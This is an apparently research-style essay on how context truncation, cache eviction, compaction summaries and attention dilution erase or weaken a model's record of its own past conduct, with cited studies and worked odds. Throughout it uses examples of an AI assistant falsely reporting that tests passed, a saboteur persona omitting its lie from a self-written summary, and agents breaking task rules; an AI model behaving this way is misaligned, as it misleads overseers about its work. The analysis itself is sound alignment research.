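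DeLise and Cromelin tested whether a model retains information after the text that supplied it has left the context window. They put a secret code in a text, added neutral filler until the code was near or beyond the edge of a 512-token window, and asked for the code at the end. The model had four candidate answers, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. They compared a rolling cache with a truncation control, which reread only the last 512 tokens.

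The rolling cache already helped when the code was still the oldest token in the window but the phrase identifying it as the secret had gone. The five models averaged 95.8 per cent with the cache and 40.2 per cent with truncation. Each model had computed the code's stored state while the phrase was still in the window. Something similar could happen with a lie. If an assistant writes "all the tests passed" just after a tool has reported failures, the stored states of that sentence may still mark it as false after the report is gone. If a model reprocesses the sentence without the report, nothing in its context shows that the sentence is false.

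Once the code itself had left the cache, the models differed widely. The last column of the table comes from a harder version, in which the model was first told that the code would follow a certain marker, and the marker and code came at least a full window later.

| Model | Code 2 tokens past the edge | Code 10 tokens past the edge | Instruction a window or more before the code, code evicted |
|---|---|---|---|
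| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30% | near chance | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35% | near chance | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 56% | near chance |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 89% | 39.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98% | 96% | 62.9% |

The published designs of Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer use sliding-window attention, so training with a window may teach a model to pass information on. DeLise and Cromelin call the association only suggestive because the models also differ in size, training and numerical precision. They kept no attention sinks, and their four-option multiple-choice test would not show whether a model could still write normal text. For persona evidence, the result means that some information can survive eviction in some models, but how much of a long record survives in a natural conversation is unknown.

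### What deployed systems delete

Large providers' documentation mostly describes truncation. In OpenAI's Responses API, which applications use to access its models, the developer chooses what happens when a conversation is too long. The default setting returns an error, while "auto" drops items from the beginning, according to RubyDoc.info's *OpenAI::Models::Responses::Response::Truncation*. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that "auto" was cutting anything above about 75,000 tokens, far below the models' limits. If this unconfirmed report is right, the effective window can be much smaller than the advertised one.

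OpenAI's Realtime API, for spoken conversations, drops the oldest messages without summarizing them unless the developer turns truncation off. OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API* put the maximum input for gpt-realtime at 28,672 tokens, of which instructions and tool descriptions may take up 16,384, so as few as 12,288 could remain for the conversation. Developers can also set the service to remove a fifth of the window at once, because every change at the beginning reduces how much stored computation it can reuse. The model has to reprocess the text after the cut, so its internal states retain nothing from the deleted messages. The instructions apparently stay, since RubyDoc.info's *OpenAI::Models::Realtime::RealtimeTruncationRetentionRatio* defines the fraction to keep in terms of "post-instruction" tokens.

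For live sessions with Gemini, Google's *Live API* offers a sliding window that discards content from the start of the conversation but always keeps the system instructions. By default, it starts cutting when the context reaches 80 per cent of the model's limit and reduces it to about 40 per cent, repeating this each time the context grows back to 80. In Google's Firebase documentation, *Manage sessions for the Live API* warns that a very low target makes the model quickly "forget" older turns.

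Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional feature that clears the oldest tool results, such as file contents or search results, and leaves the dialogue in place. By default it acts once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. It leaves the older tool calls visible and replaces each cleared result with a placeholder, so the prompt at least shows that something is missing. Because the edit happens before the prompt reaches Claude, this is also truncation, but only of selected passages.

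Tool results are often needed to tell an honest report from a false one, so they can be evidence about the persona even though the assistant did not write them. If a tool's output listed three failed tests and the assistant then claimed that all had passed, clearing the output leaves the claim in place but removes much of its evidence about the persona, because an honest assistant could have made the same claim.

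A message limit in Docker's software for running agents has the reverse effect. According to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, the software drops the oldest messages first but always protects system and user messages, so it removes the assistant's replies and the tool messages. The remaining messages show what users asked for, but a good assistant and a harmful one may well have received the same requests. Only users' reactions, such as a complaint about an invented result, still give evidence of how the assistant behaved.

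llama.cpp, a program for running open models on one's own hardware, evicts tokens from its cache when "context shift" is on and the context fills up during generation. The code in GitLink's *server : remove self-extend features (#9860)* keeps a chosen number of initial tokens and by default deletes the stored states of the older half of the rest. A single request can undergo both truncation and eviction. In Debian's *test_ctx_shift.py*, the server has room for 256 tokens and receives a prompt of 301. It cuts the prompt to the last 173 tokens before processing it, then shifts the cache when the reply fills the remaining space.

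The maintainer of llama.cpp, ggerganov (2025), proposed turning context shift off by default because it caused confusion, and Debian's *LLAMA-SERVER(1)* lists it as off. The number of initial tokens to keep defaults to zero, so a user who turns context shift on without changing that number can lose the system prompt along with the oldest turns.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer compaction, which replaces the history with a summary.

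### A thousand turns with a window of two hundred

Suppose a conversation has run for 1,000 turns, with a window that keeps the last 200 and a pinned system prompt, which the software never removes. At turn 300 the assistant falsely claimed that its tests had passed, but the other 999 turns were good. Suppose also that the post-trained model, given its system prompt, starts with equal weight on a good persona and a harmful one that behaves badly once in a thousand turns. If the false claim is worth 5 nats in favour of the harmful persona, a model with the whole conversation in context would favour that persona by 4 nats, or about 55 to 1, because the 999 good turns are together worth only about 1 nat against it.

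Under truncation, the model reads only the prompt and turns 801 to 1,000. These provide 0.2 nats of evidence for the good persona, or odds of 1.2 to 1. Truncation removes four fifths of the good record and, more importantly, the one bad act, which would have turned the odds against the good persona. Turn 801 directly follows the prompt, as if the conversation had started there.

If the software cuts the history in half each time, as Google's does by default, only 100 turns remain after a cut. This makes little difference for the persona above but matters more for one that acts badly once in twenty turns. With equal prior weights, the chance of a bad act on the next turn is about one in 3,400 just after a cut, more than a hundred times as high as with 200 clean turns in view.

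With sliding-window attention, all 1,000 turns remain in the text, but a windowed layer at turn 1,000 can't directly read the false claim at turn 300. Information about the claim has to pass through at least four layers to cover the 700 turns. The system prompt also remains in the text, but it is even further back and has to be relayed the same way. If the model also has layers with full attention, they can read both directly. Depending on how much information gets through, the odds could be between 55 to 1 for the harmful persona and 1.2 to 1 for the good one, and they could fall outside that range if the information is distorted.

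With cache eviction, the cache contains the states of the prompt and of turns 801 to 1,000. The model computed the states for turn 801 while turns 601 to 800 were still in the cache, and those states had drawn on earlier ones. The false claim again needs at least four layers to reach the end of the conversation. In DeLise and Cromelin's longest prompts, the instruction was about three and a half windows from the end, proportionally the same distance. But their window was only 512 tokens, and a code is easy to notice in neutral filler. Weak evidence spread over hundreds of turns may be much harder to pass on.

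Anything that survives in the cache lasts only as long as the cache does. If the software discards the cache and later rebuilds it from the prompt and the last 200 turns, the model computes all states again without the deleted text. Eviction then has the same effect as truncation, and the same visible conversation can produce different replies before and after the rebuild. This applies to both good and bad conclusions. A model that has turned hostile might stay hostile after the cause has left the cache, and return to normal after a rebuild.

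### What a pinned prompt preserves

With a pinned prompt $p$ and truncation, the log-odds at turn 1,000 are

$$\log \frac{P(H \mid p)}{P(G \mid p)} + \sum_{s=801}^{1000} e_s$$

The first term is the post-trained model's prior given its system prompt. Pinning the prompt keeps this term from reverting to the model's prior without a prompt. But the term is the same at turn 1,000 as at turn 1, even if the assistant lied at turn 300, because the prompt describes the persona the developer intended and doesn't record how the model behaved.

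How much that helps depends on which other persona needs to be ruled out. A prompt that describes a polite bank assistant is strong evidence against a pirate but hardly any against a deceiver posing as a bank assistant, because the same prompt could introduce a sincere assistant or a deceiver. If Nardo is right that rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them, a long list of prohibitions might make the deceiver slightly more likely.

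Developers can pin conversation turns as well as the prompt. Google permanently keeps certain "prefix turns" at the start of the context, and these could show the assistant behaving well. Turns that a developer wrote in advance are examples of the intended behaviour, much like the prompt, but turns selected from a real conversation are a biased sample. A persona that misbehaves on one turn in twenty would still produce plenty of good turns to choose from, so a model that treated the selection as a complete record would overestimate the evidence for the good persona.

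## What a summary keeps of the record

Unlike truncation, compaction replaces turns with a summary that can keep something from every one of them, even the first. How much the summary keeps about the persona depends on the software's instructions to the summarizing model and on what that model leaves out.

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) gives a complete example of how a context is summarized. RECAP is a method for training agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by calling tools such as a search engine. When the context reaches a fixed size limit, the software pauses the task and gives the model an instruction to write a "handoff summary for another agent" that covers progress and key decisions, important constraints and observations, the remaining steps, and any data needed to continue.

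The software then builds a new context: the original task prompt, followed by the summary and a word-for-word copy of the most recent interaction (one action by the agent and the tool's output). It deletes everything else, including any earlier summary, so by the third compaction the model has only what two successive summaries kept of the earliest interactions. As with truncation, the model's internal states hold nothing from the deleted turns.

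The message introducing the summary says "another agent started to solve this problem". A model that took this literally would have little reason to treat the conduct described in the summary as evidence about its own persona.

Other systems differ in when they compact and how much they keep. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that agent software usually compacts once the context window is 90 to 95 per cent full. The version they tested keeps only the system prompt and the summary, dropping even the user's first message. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Slipstream* that Anthropic recommends compacting some workloads at only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. Compacting earlier produces more summaries per task, with fewer turns of evidence between them.

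### What the instructions ask for

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and checked each for requests for facts, decisions, plans, or the user's goals and constraints. Counting weaker forms, 23 contain a request for facts, 20 for goals or constraints, 18 for decisions and 17 for remaining work. Six contain none of these requests. The survey leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the compaction services of OpenAI and Anthropic, because their prompts are unpublished.

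None of the four categories covers the assistant's behavior or tone, so the counts can't show how many prompts request that information. The full text of two prompts contains no such request. The prompt in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, requires sections for decisions, open tasks, constraints and rules, pending requests from the user, and exact identifiers such as file names. It instructs the summarizing model to focus on factual content and to attribute preferences and disagreements to the right user. Neither this prompt nor RECAP's requests a record of whether the assistant was honest, careful or rude, though a summarizing model could still mention a false report under "observations".

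### The summary as evidence

Let $K$ be the persona, $X$ the transcript and $S$ the summary. Suppose that the persona can affect the summary only through the transcript, as when a separate model writes it. Then

$$I(K;S) \le I(K;X)$$

where $I(K;X)$, the mutual information, is the average amount in nats that the transcript reveals about the persona. This is the data-processing inequality: rewriting a text can't add information about who produced it. The two sides are equal only if all transcripts that could lead to the same summary favour the same persona equally strongly.

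The inequality holds on average, and a particular summary can still make a record look better or worse than it was. The likelihood ratio of a summary is

$$\frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid G)} = \mathbb{E}_{G}\!\left[\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid G)} \,\middle|\, S\right]$$

The right side averages the ratio over all the transcripts the good persona might have produced that would lead to this summary. If a summarizing model describes excellent and mediocre records in the same words, this averaging makes a mediocre record look better than it is.

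In most agent software, the model that did the work also writes the summary. The summary is then another turn by the same persona, so it can add evidence about that persona. For example, a saboteur might leave out its own lie. Such a summary can provide at most the evidence in the transcript plus whatever the model reveals by how it summarizes. OpenClaw gives the summarizing model a separate role, "context summarization assistant", which may reduce the evidence that the summary adds.

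A typical summary might list that the assistant added a login page, fixed a date bug and still has three failing tests to repair. A good persona and a patient saboteur who had done the same work would leave almost the same list. Suppose the post-trained model, given its system prompt, starts with equal weight on the two personas. Suppose also that 200 good turns provide 10 nats of evidence for the good persona, or 0.05 per turn, while the summary provides only 0.5 nats, and that the software keeps four turns word for word.

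| What the model can read | Evidence for the good persona | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 turns | 10 nats | about 22,000 to 1 |
| Summary and four turns | 0.7 nats | 2 to 1 |
| Four turns without a summary | 0.2 nats | 1.2 to 1 |

New turns supply new evidence, so repeated compaction does not drive the total to zero. Suppose each summary preserved a twentieth of the evidence in the context, and the 200 turns between summaries added 10 nats. Ignoring the turns kept word for word, the total would eventually cycle between about 0.5 nats just after each compaction and about 10.5 just before the next. However long the task ran, the total would never go much above one cycle's worth of evidence, and the model's uncertainty about its persona would be greatest right after each summary.

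### Verdicts and tallies

A summary can state a conclusion about the assistant's character, such as "the assistant has been honest throughout". That sentence is evidence of honesty only if the summarizing model writes it more often about honest assistants than about dishonest ones. If the model wrote it about every honest assistant and 5 per cent of dishonest ones, the sentence would favour honesty by a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1, or about 3 nats.

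A tally of turns and slips could preserve far more. When two personas differ only in how often they slip, those two counts contain all the evidence in the record. "200 turns, no slips" would preserve the full 10 nats in a few words. Even if the summarizing model missed one slip in twenty, independently each time, the tally would still provide about 9.5 nats. But the model must be able to identify slips, and it would count any kind it never detects as good behaviour.

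A careless summary of the earlier 1,000-turn conversation could also present the assistant's false claim about its tests as fact and omit the tool output that disproved it. A summary that recorded the claim as a lie but left out the good turns would instead overstate the evidence for the harmful persona. The lie alone favours that persona by about 148 to 1, whereas the whole transcript favours it by 55 to 1.

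Errors like these affect what agents do. Min and Chen examined OpenClaw's summaries on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out errands in simulated apps. In one task, the user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not requested. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the failure came from an action that followed a particular summary entry. Tool outputs did not support 22 of those entries and contradicted another three. After compaction, the agent can't tell which entries came from tool results and which the summarizing model made up.

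Only 20.5 per cent of the decisions and open tasks that lacked a source appeared again in the next summary, and 5.3 per cent were still there three summaries later. Each summary still contained about four of them, because the model kept writing new ones. If statements about character behave the same way, a verdict will probably disappear after a compaction or two, whether it is accurate or mistaken. Min and Chen did not track such statements. In their checks, about 91 per cent of unsupported entries were correct, almost the same share as for supported ones.

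Omission may be the bigger problem. In about 90 per cent of the failures that Chen and colleagues attributed to compaction in web-browsing and coding tasks, the summary had left out something the agent later needed. In one failure, an agent had three candidate answers and had partly verified the right one. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to the right answer.

### Rules survive better than a record of conduct

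Salle and colleagues tested how compaction affects performance on long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about as well when the software compacted at 160,000 tokens as at 380,000. Earlier compaction hurt the older GPT-5.3-Codex more. On a benchmark where agents try to reproduce research papers, it scored 0.38 with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. No alternative method consistently beat the default, in which the model summarizes its own work.

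The researchers attribute this robustness partly to the benchmarks, where each task has a fixed goal and the agent's code stays on disk, so the agent can reread much of what the summary omitted. The task's rules are harder to recover. In ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its behaviour, the first message forbids copying the original, using the internet, and deriving the new program from the old one. After compaction, the agent can see these rules only if the summary repeats them.

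Although the summarization prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Losses add up because once a summary omits a rule, later summaries have nothing to copy it from. The later averages may also reflect which models compact most often. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

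Rules did better in real coding sessions. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 user constraints from 44 sessions and used a model to judge whether the next summary preserved them. It judged that 81 per cent survived, although a judge from another model family put the figure at 75.5. The type of constraint mattered more than the average suggests:

| What the user specified | Lost at the next compaction |
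|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should leave alone | 36.8% |

An earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which Salle and colleagues cite, found that only about 17 per cent of constraints survived compaction. It mainly used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and simulated compaction by cutting histories at 100,000 tokens.

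A summary can preserve a rule much more easily than persona evidence. The summarizing model can copy "do not use the internet" word for word and lose nothing. When persona evidence is spread over 200 turns at 0.05 nats each, no single sentence is worth copying. Quoting ten turns in full would preserve only half a nat of the total ten, and less if the model had chosen the best ones. The model could instead judge the assistant's conduct or count instances of it, but that takes more than copying.

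Salle and colleagues suspect that models write down enough to continue a task but neglect what they need to do it correctly, such as rules. A record of past honesty would probably be left out more often than a rule, because it is even less useful for the next step.

When a summary drops a rule, later turns also provide weaker evidence about the persona. Downloading the original program points towards a harmful persona when the internet ban is in context, but a good persona that couldn't see the ban might do the same. In these experiments, however, cheating began before the first compaction, so missing rules can't explain how it started. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead cause the omission, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to repeat it in the summary.

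### Persona drift across compactions

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured persona-related answers before and after compaction in real coding sessions. The 57 sessions came from 29 donors using Claude Code or Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these sessions, 42 contained a total of 169 compactions.

To measure a session without disturbing it, the researchers copied the context at a chosen point, added a question to the copy, recorded the answer and threw the copy away. The questions included "What's your favorite programming language and why?" and "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" A Claude model then scored each answer from 0, for example for committing to Python without any disclaimer, to 3, for disclaiming personal preferences. The tested model also answered the questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. The drift gap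 is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

In the main comparison, 23 models from ten organizations read the same Claude Code session, which had 1,242 user turns and, because of tool use, 9,643 messages. The researchers tested 22 of the models at 12 points and the other at one. On five questions about coding and the self, 17 models had a gap of at least 0.30.

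| Model | Score after filler | Score after the session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.53 | 1.70 | +0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Kimi K2.6, the model tested at a single point, had the largest gap, +1.00. Opus 4.1 barely changed because it already expressed preferences after filler, so a small gap doesn't always mean a reserved assistant. Most of the models were reading a transcript that a different model had written, so the comparison shows how they respond to Claude's conversation, not how they change during their own.

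The size of the effect depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of 0.165 according to the main judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to +0.166. The gap also varied widely among newer models. In September 2026 tests, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

Compaction made little difference to the gap, which changed by −0.03 on average over the 169 events (95 per cent confidence interval −0.074 to +0.019). Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change within 0.08 as equivalent to none. The gap averaged 0.165, so the interval rules out a complete reset in the typical case, but not a partial one of up to nearly half the gap.

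If compaction returns a model to its prior, answers after compaction should resemble those after filler. Filler contains almost no evidence about the persona, so those answers roughly show how the post-trained model behaves before any conversation has influenced it. The results are evidence against a lasting return to the prior, but they don't show that the summaries preserved the earlier record, because the drift appears after very little text. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single message of the session, and Sonnet 4.6 reached the same value by message 25. Shuffled text from the real session and text from unrelated sessions had nearly the same effect as the session itself. A summary of coding work plus a few new turns may therefore be enough to restore the drift.

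The timing of the snapshots could also hide a brief reset. In the session used for the 23-model comparison, the snapshots after compaction came 100 messages later, which was long enough for some models to drift again.

The drift was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards, so ContextEcho mostly measures evidence that any recent stretch of work can supply. Evidence against a persona that lies once in a thousand turns accumulates slowly, and a few new messages can't replace it. Compaction could discard nearly all of that evidence without changing the drift score.

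### What a single reminder restores

Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the drift with a short exchange they call an anchor. The user first reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user. In a second message, the user asks for a one-line command and shows the format. Both messages have scripted replies, and the whole exchange takes about 78 tokens. The anchor raised almost every tested model's score to near the top of the scale. With Sonnet 4.5, the effect showed no decline after 20 further exchanges.

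On ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the researchers compared the anchor with other insertions:

| Text added to the context | Average score, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions, given twice without the example | 2.99 |

An unrelated exchange in the same form produced about a third of the anchor's improvement, so part of the effect comes from almost any orderly interruption. The reminder also tells the model that it has no preferences, and the judge gives higher scores to answers that include this claim. The rest of the improvement may therefore come from the model following an instruction, without any change in how it weighs the personas. A deceiver posing as an assistant would follow the same instruction, so the anchor does little to rule one out.

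The drift isn't evidence of harm either. An assistant that names Python as its favourite language hasn't acted against anyone, and the models' answers about who they were hardly changed. Ding and colleagues say the measure reflects register, meaning the manner of an answer, and warn against using it to rank models by safety. They did find some practical problems after the long session. Several models wrote much longer answers, and the four Claude models in the main comparison more often ignored a request for a single command with no introduction.

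RECAP's training method suggests a way to test for harmful personas more directly. Jiang and colleagues compare the model's probabilities for its next actions when it reads the compacted context $\tilde{h}$ and when it reads the original history $h$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{h}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h)\right)$$

This divergence is zero when the two contexts lead to the same probabilities. A small model trained both to finish its tasks and to keep the divergence low scored 4.6 percentage points higher on a web-research benchmark and 4.3 points higher on a coding benchmark than one trained on task success alone.

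On ordinary tasks, the divergence could be small despite a large loss of persona evidence. In the example with 200 turns, compaction raises the harmful persona's weight from about one in 22,000 to one in three, but the divergence is zero if both personas would take the same next step. The difference would appear only where the personas would act differently, such as when the model has a chance to hide a failed test. Researchers could put a model in that situation with the full transcript, with the summary, and with neither, and compare how often it hides the failure.

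## Why text still in the window can count for less

When a conversation fits in the window, software doesn't need to cut or summarize it, and the model can read every turn. A transformer may still use less of the evidence than an ideal Bayesian reader would, because attention divides a total weight of one among the available tokens, and each new token takes some weight from the rest.

### Dilution of a fixed passage

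To set the weights, the model compares the current token with the key of each earlier token and gives each of them a score. Softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum. Suppose that $m$ relevant tokens all score $d$ higher than $n$ other tokens. Together they receive a share of

$$\frac{m e^{d}}{m e^{d} + n}$$

A 100-token rule whose attention scores exceed those of other tokens by $d = 3$ gets half the attention weight when the context holds 2,000 other tokens. With 100,000 others it gets 2 per cent, even though its scores have not changed. This drop is called attention dilution, and some researchers use it to explain why models fail to follow their instructions in long conversations.

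The rule would need a lead of 6.9 to keep its half share. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that with softmax the lead must grow with the logarithm of the text's length, and proposes a different function that needs only a fixed lead. The softmax requirement is not impossible to meet, because a logarithm grows slowly. Fifty times as much text requires a lead only 3.9 larger.

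Designers can also build this growth into the model. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposed multiplying all attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. In a translation test, this helped significantly when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and then translated longer ones, but made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths. In the example above, the multiplication would raise the lead from 3 to about 4.5 and leave the rule with 8 or 9 per cent of the weight instead of 2.

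Hayase and Karakida (2026) note in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that such rescaling is now widely used, though proposed formulas range from the square root of the logarithm to its square. They show that the right amount depends on how many competing tokens score close to the top one. This makes a single telling turn in a long conversation harder to pick out, because many other turns will look much like it.

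Dilution still causes failures in practice. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) studied models picking out relevant documents from contexts of roughly a million tokens, and attributes their errors to softmax weight being spread across so many tokens. Its proposed remedies include length-dependent scores and a shortlist of documents, which excludes most tokens from the softmax.

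### Why a small share can still matter

The formula describes one attention head, and each layer runs several in parallel. One head may spread its weight over the whole text while another puts nearly all of it on the rule. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that heads differ so much in the scaling they need that no single method suits them all. The average weight on a passage can therefore fall even when one head still gives it a lot of weight.

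Attention weight is also a poor measure of influence, because a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its weight. The attention sinks at the start of a text receive a lot of weight, yet replacing those tokens with line breaks hardly changed the predictions of Llama 2 13B.

Information also reaches the current token indirectly, through the tokens in between. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) derived an upper limit on how much an input token can affect the final state by adding up the weights along all the paths between them. In a three-layer network, the last token has one path to the final state, whereas a token 100 positions earlier has 5,151. The limit treats the attention weights as fixed, and many paths may carry almost nothing. Still, a rule that gets 2 per cent of the current token's attention may have more influence than that,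 because hundreds of intermediate tokens have already attended to it.

### A growing record and its average

A record of good conduct grows with the conversation, unlike a rule in the system prompt or a single false claim, so its total share of the weight can hold steady even as each turn's share shrinks. Suppose each token that shows good conduct again has a lead of 3, and there are always 20 other tokens for each one. The record then gets half of the weight whether there are 2,000 other tokens or 100,000.

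The log-odds between two personas are a sum of evidence across tokens, but attention returns a weighted average of the tokens' values. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) translates a formal language for counting into transformers. Because attention averages, its construction has to store each running count divided by (position + 1).

A clean record of 10,000 turns is strong evidence against a persona that misbehaves once in a thousand turns, but a clean record of 200 turns is very weak evidence. The proportion of good turns is 100 per cent in both records, so the extra evidence comes only from the length. A model that registered only the proportion would get no more evidence from the longer record than from the shorter one, as if the context window had cut off the extra turns.

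Barbero and colleagues prove that a transformer can't count if its tokens have no information about position and can attend to later text as well as earlier text. This result doesn't normally apply to chatbots, because their tokens have positional information and can't attend to later text. Chatbots can also compare the record with something of fixed size. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) shows that a start token lets softmax attention recover how often a symbol occurs, because each extra copy of the symbol leaves less weight for the start token. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) uses a token that attends to copies of itself. Each copy gets a weight close to one divided by the number of copies, and later calculations can invert that weight to get the count.

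These methods preserve the number in a compressed form. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, analysed a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text with the help of a marker at the end. If the text consists of $n$ spaces, they receive a share of

$$\frac{n}{n+\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the marker's weight divided by that of one space. The same formula can stand for good turns. With $\gamma = 100$, it gives:

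| Good turns | Share of the weight |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% |

The first good turn raises the share by about one percentage point, and the 1,001st by only 0.008. A later calculation has to magnify these shrinking steps to recover the number of good turns. Shaffy and colleagues prove that a linear formula with rounding to the nearest whole number can do this up to any chosen maximum length, but the model's parameters must grow with that length. If attention added up the tokens' contributions without softmax's division, a model with fixed parameters could count exactly at every length.

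A persona posterior needs far less precision than a count of spaces. Once the evidence against a harmful persona reaches 10 nats, it hardly matters whether the true figure is 10 or 500. The compression does most damage to weak evidence, such as 0.001 nats per turn, because the record is then little use unless the model can distinguish a thousand turns from ten thousand. The proofs also concern what parameters could do in one layer, not what training produces in a model with dozens of layers.

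### How far real models can count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models on a simple version of this problem, counting identical items separated by delimiters. Every model with a measurable limit lost count abruptly, at a median of 50 items. The highest limit was 627, while Claude Fable 5's was 317 and Claude Sonnet 5's was 89. One leading model's limit fell from 89 to 19 when a different symbol separated the items. Between the earliest and latest release years, the median limit rose by a factor of 1.6, while context windows grew about 80-fold.

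Dai and Fan also looked for the count inside six open-weight models. Beyond each model's limit, a linear formula applied to an early layer no longer gave exact readings, but the readings were still higher for longer strings. The same kind of formula applied to the last layer gave lower readings as the true count rose. The models' internal states therefore held some information about the total that was missing from their answers.

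When researchers replaced the states of the last few items with those from another string, the model carried that string's count forward. This suggests that the latest tokens hold a running total, so the model doesn't rely only on averaging the whole text again at each step. The model could carry forward a running estimate of the persona in the same way.

Dai and Fan had 77 models count identical items with and without written reasoning, and found no median improvement from the reasoning. They attribute this to the items being identical, so that a model can't tie a note such as "37 so far" to a place in the string. On tasks with a running value to write down, three of the models handled up to several times as many steps as the number of items they could count. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), in which models counted up to 20 items in passages of up to 100,000 tokens,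 reports that reasoning improves long-context counting. Turns in a conversation are also easier to tell apart than identical items, so a model that stopped to list the assistant's slips might do much better than one that simply wrote the next reply.

Dai and Fan's result shows that a model can have every item in context and still get the total wrong. They do not claim that a model must be able to count to do long tasks well.

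A model can also miss an exception in a long, uniform record. Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, a row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. At about 300 digits, it started to answer "one". It did better when the prompt hinted that the digit might not be a one, and when the row alternated between ones and zeros. For the same reason, a model might have trouble noticing a single lie after hundreds of similar honest reports, although real reports vary more than a row of ones.

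### Lost in the middle

Concern about text that models can read but don't use goes back mainly to Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave each model a question with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position. With 20 passages, or roughly 3,000 tokens, the models answered correctly this often:

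| Model | Answer in passage 1 | Passage 5 | Passage 10 | Passage 15 | Passage 20 | No passages given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Language models often answer more accurately when the relevant passage is near the start or end of the context than when it is in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo was less accurate with the relevant passage in the middle than with no passages at all. Position affected Claude 1.3 and MPT much less.

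In a second task, the models received up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect. GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window fell to 45.6 per cent when the pair was at the worst position in the list. It scored 100 per cent when the prompt gave the wanted identifier before the list as well as after it, so that the model had it in advance. The same change did little for the questions about Wikipedia.

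If the curve applied to conversations, the model would be relatively likely to use persona evidence in the system prompt and the first few turns, which fall at the curve's high left end. It would be more likely to overlook the false claim at turn 300 of a 1,000-turn conversation, because that claim has hundreds of turns on either side.

### Position effects in later models

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, explain why later studies didn't always find the U. They tested six open-weight models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, putting a short relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text. The effect of position depended on how full the window was. The U appeared while the input filled less than about half of the window. When the input filled more, accuracy for passages at the beginning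 dropped to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy for passages at the end held steady.

*HELMET* (2024) found something similar in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with recent text, and for long inputs they often recalled a fact from the middle better than one from the very start. As a conversation grew, such a model would be at risk of overlooking turns in the middle first, and later the opening turns as well.

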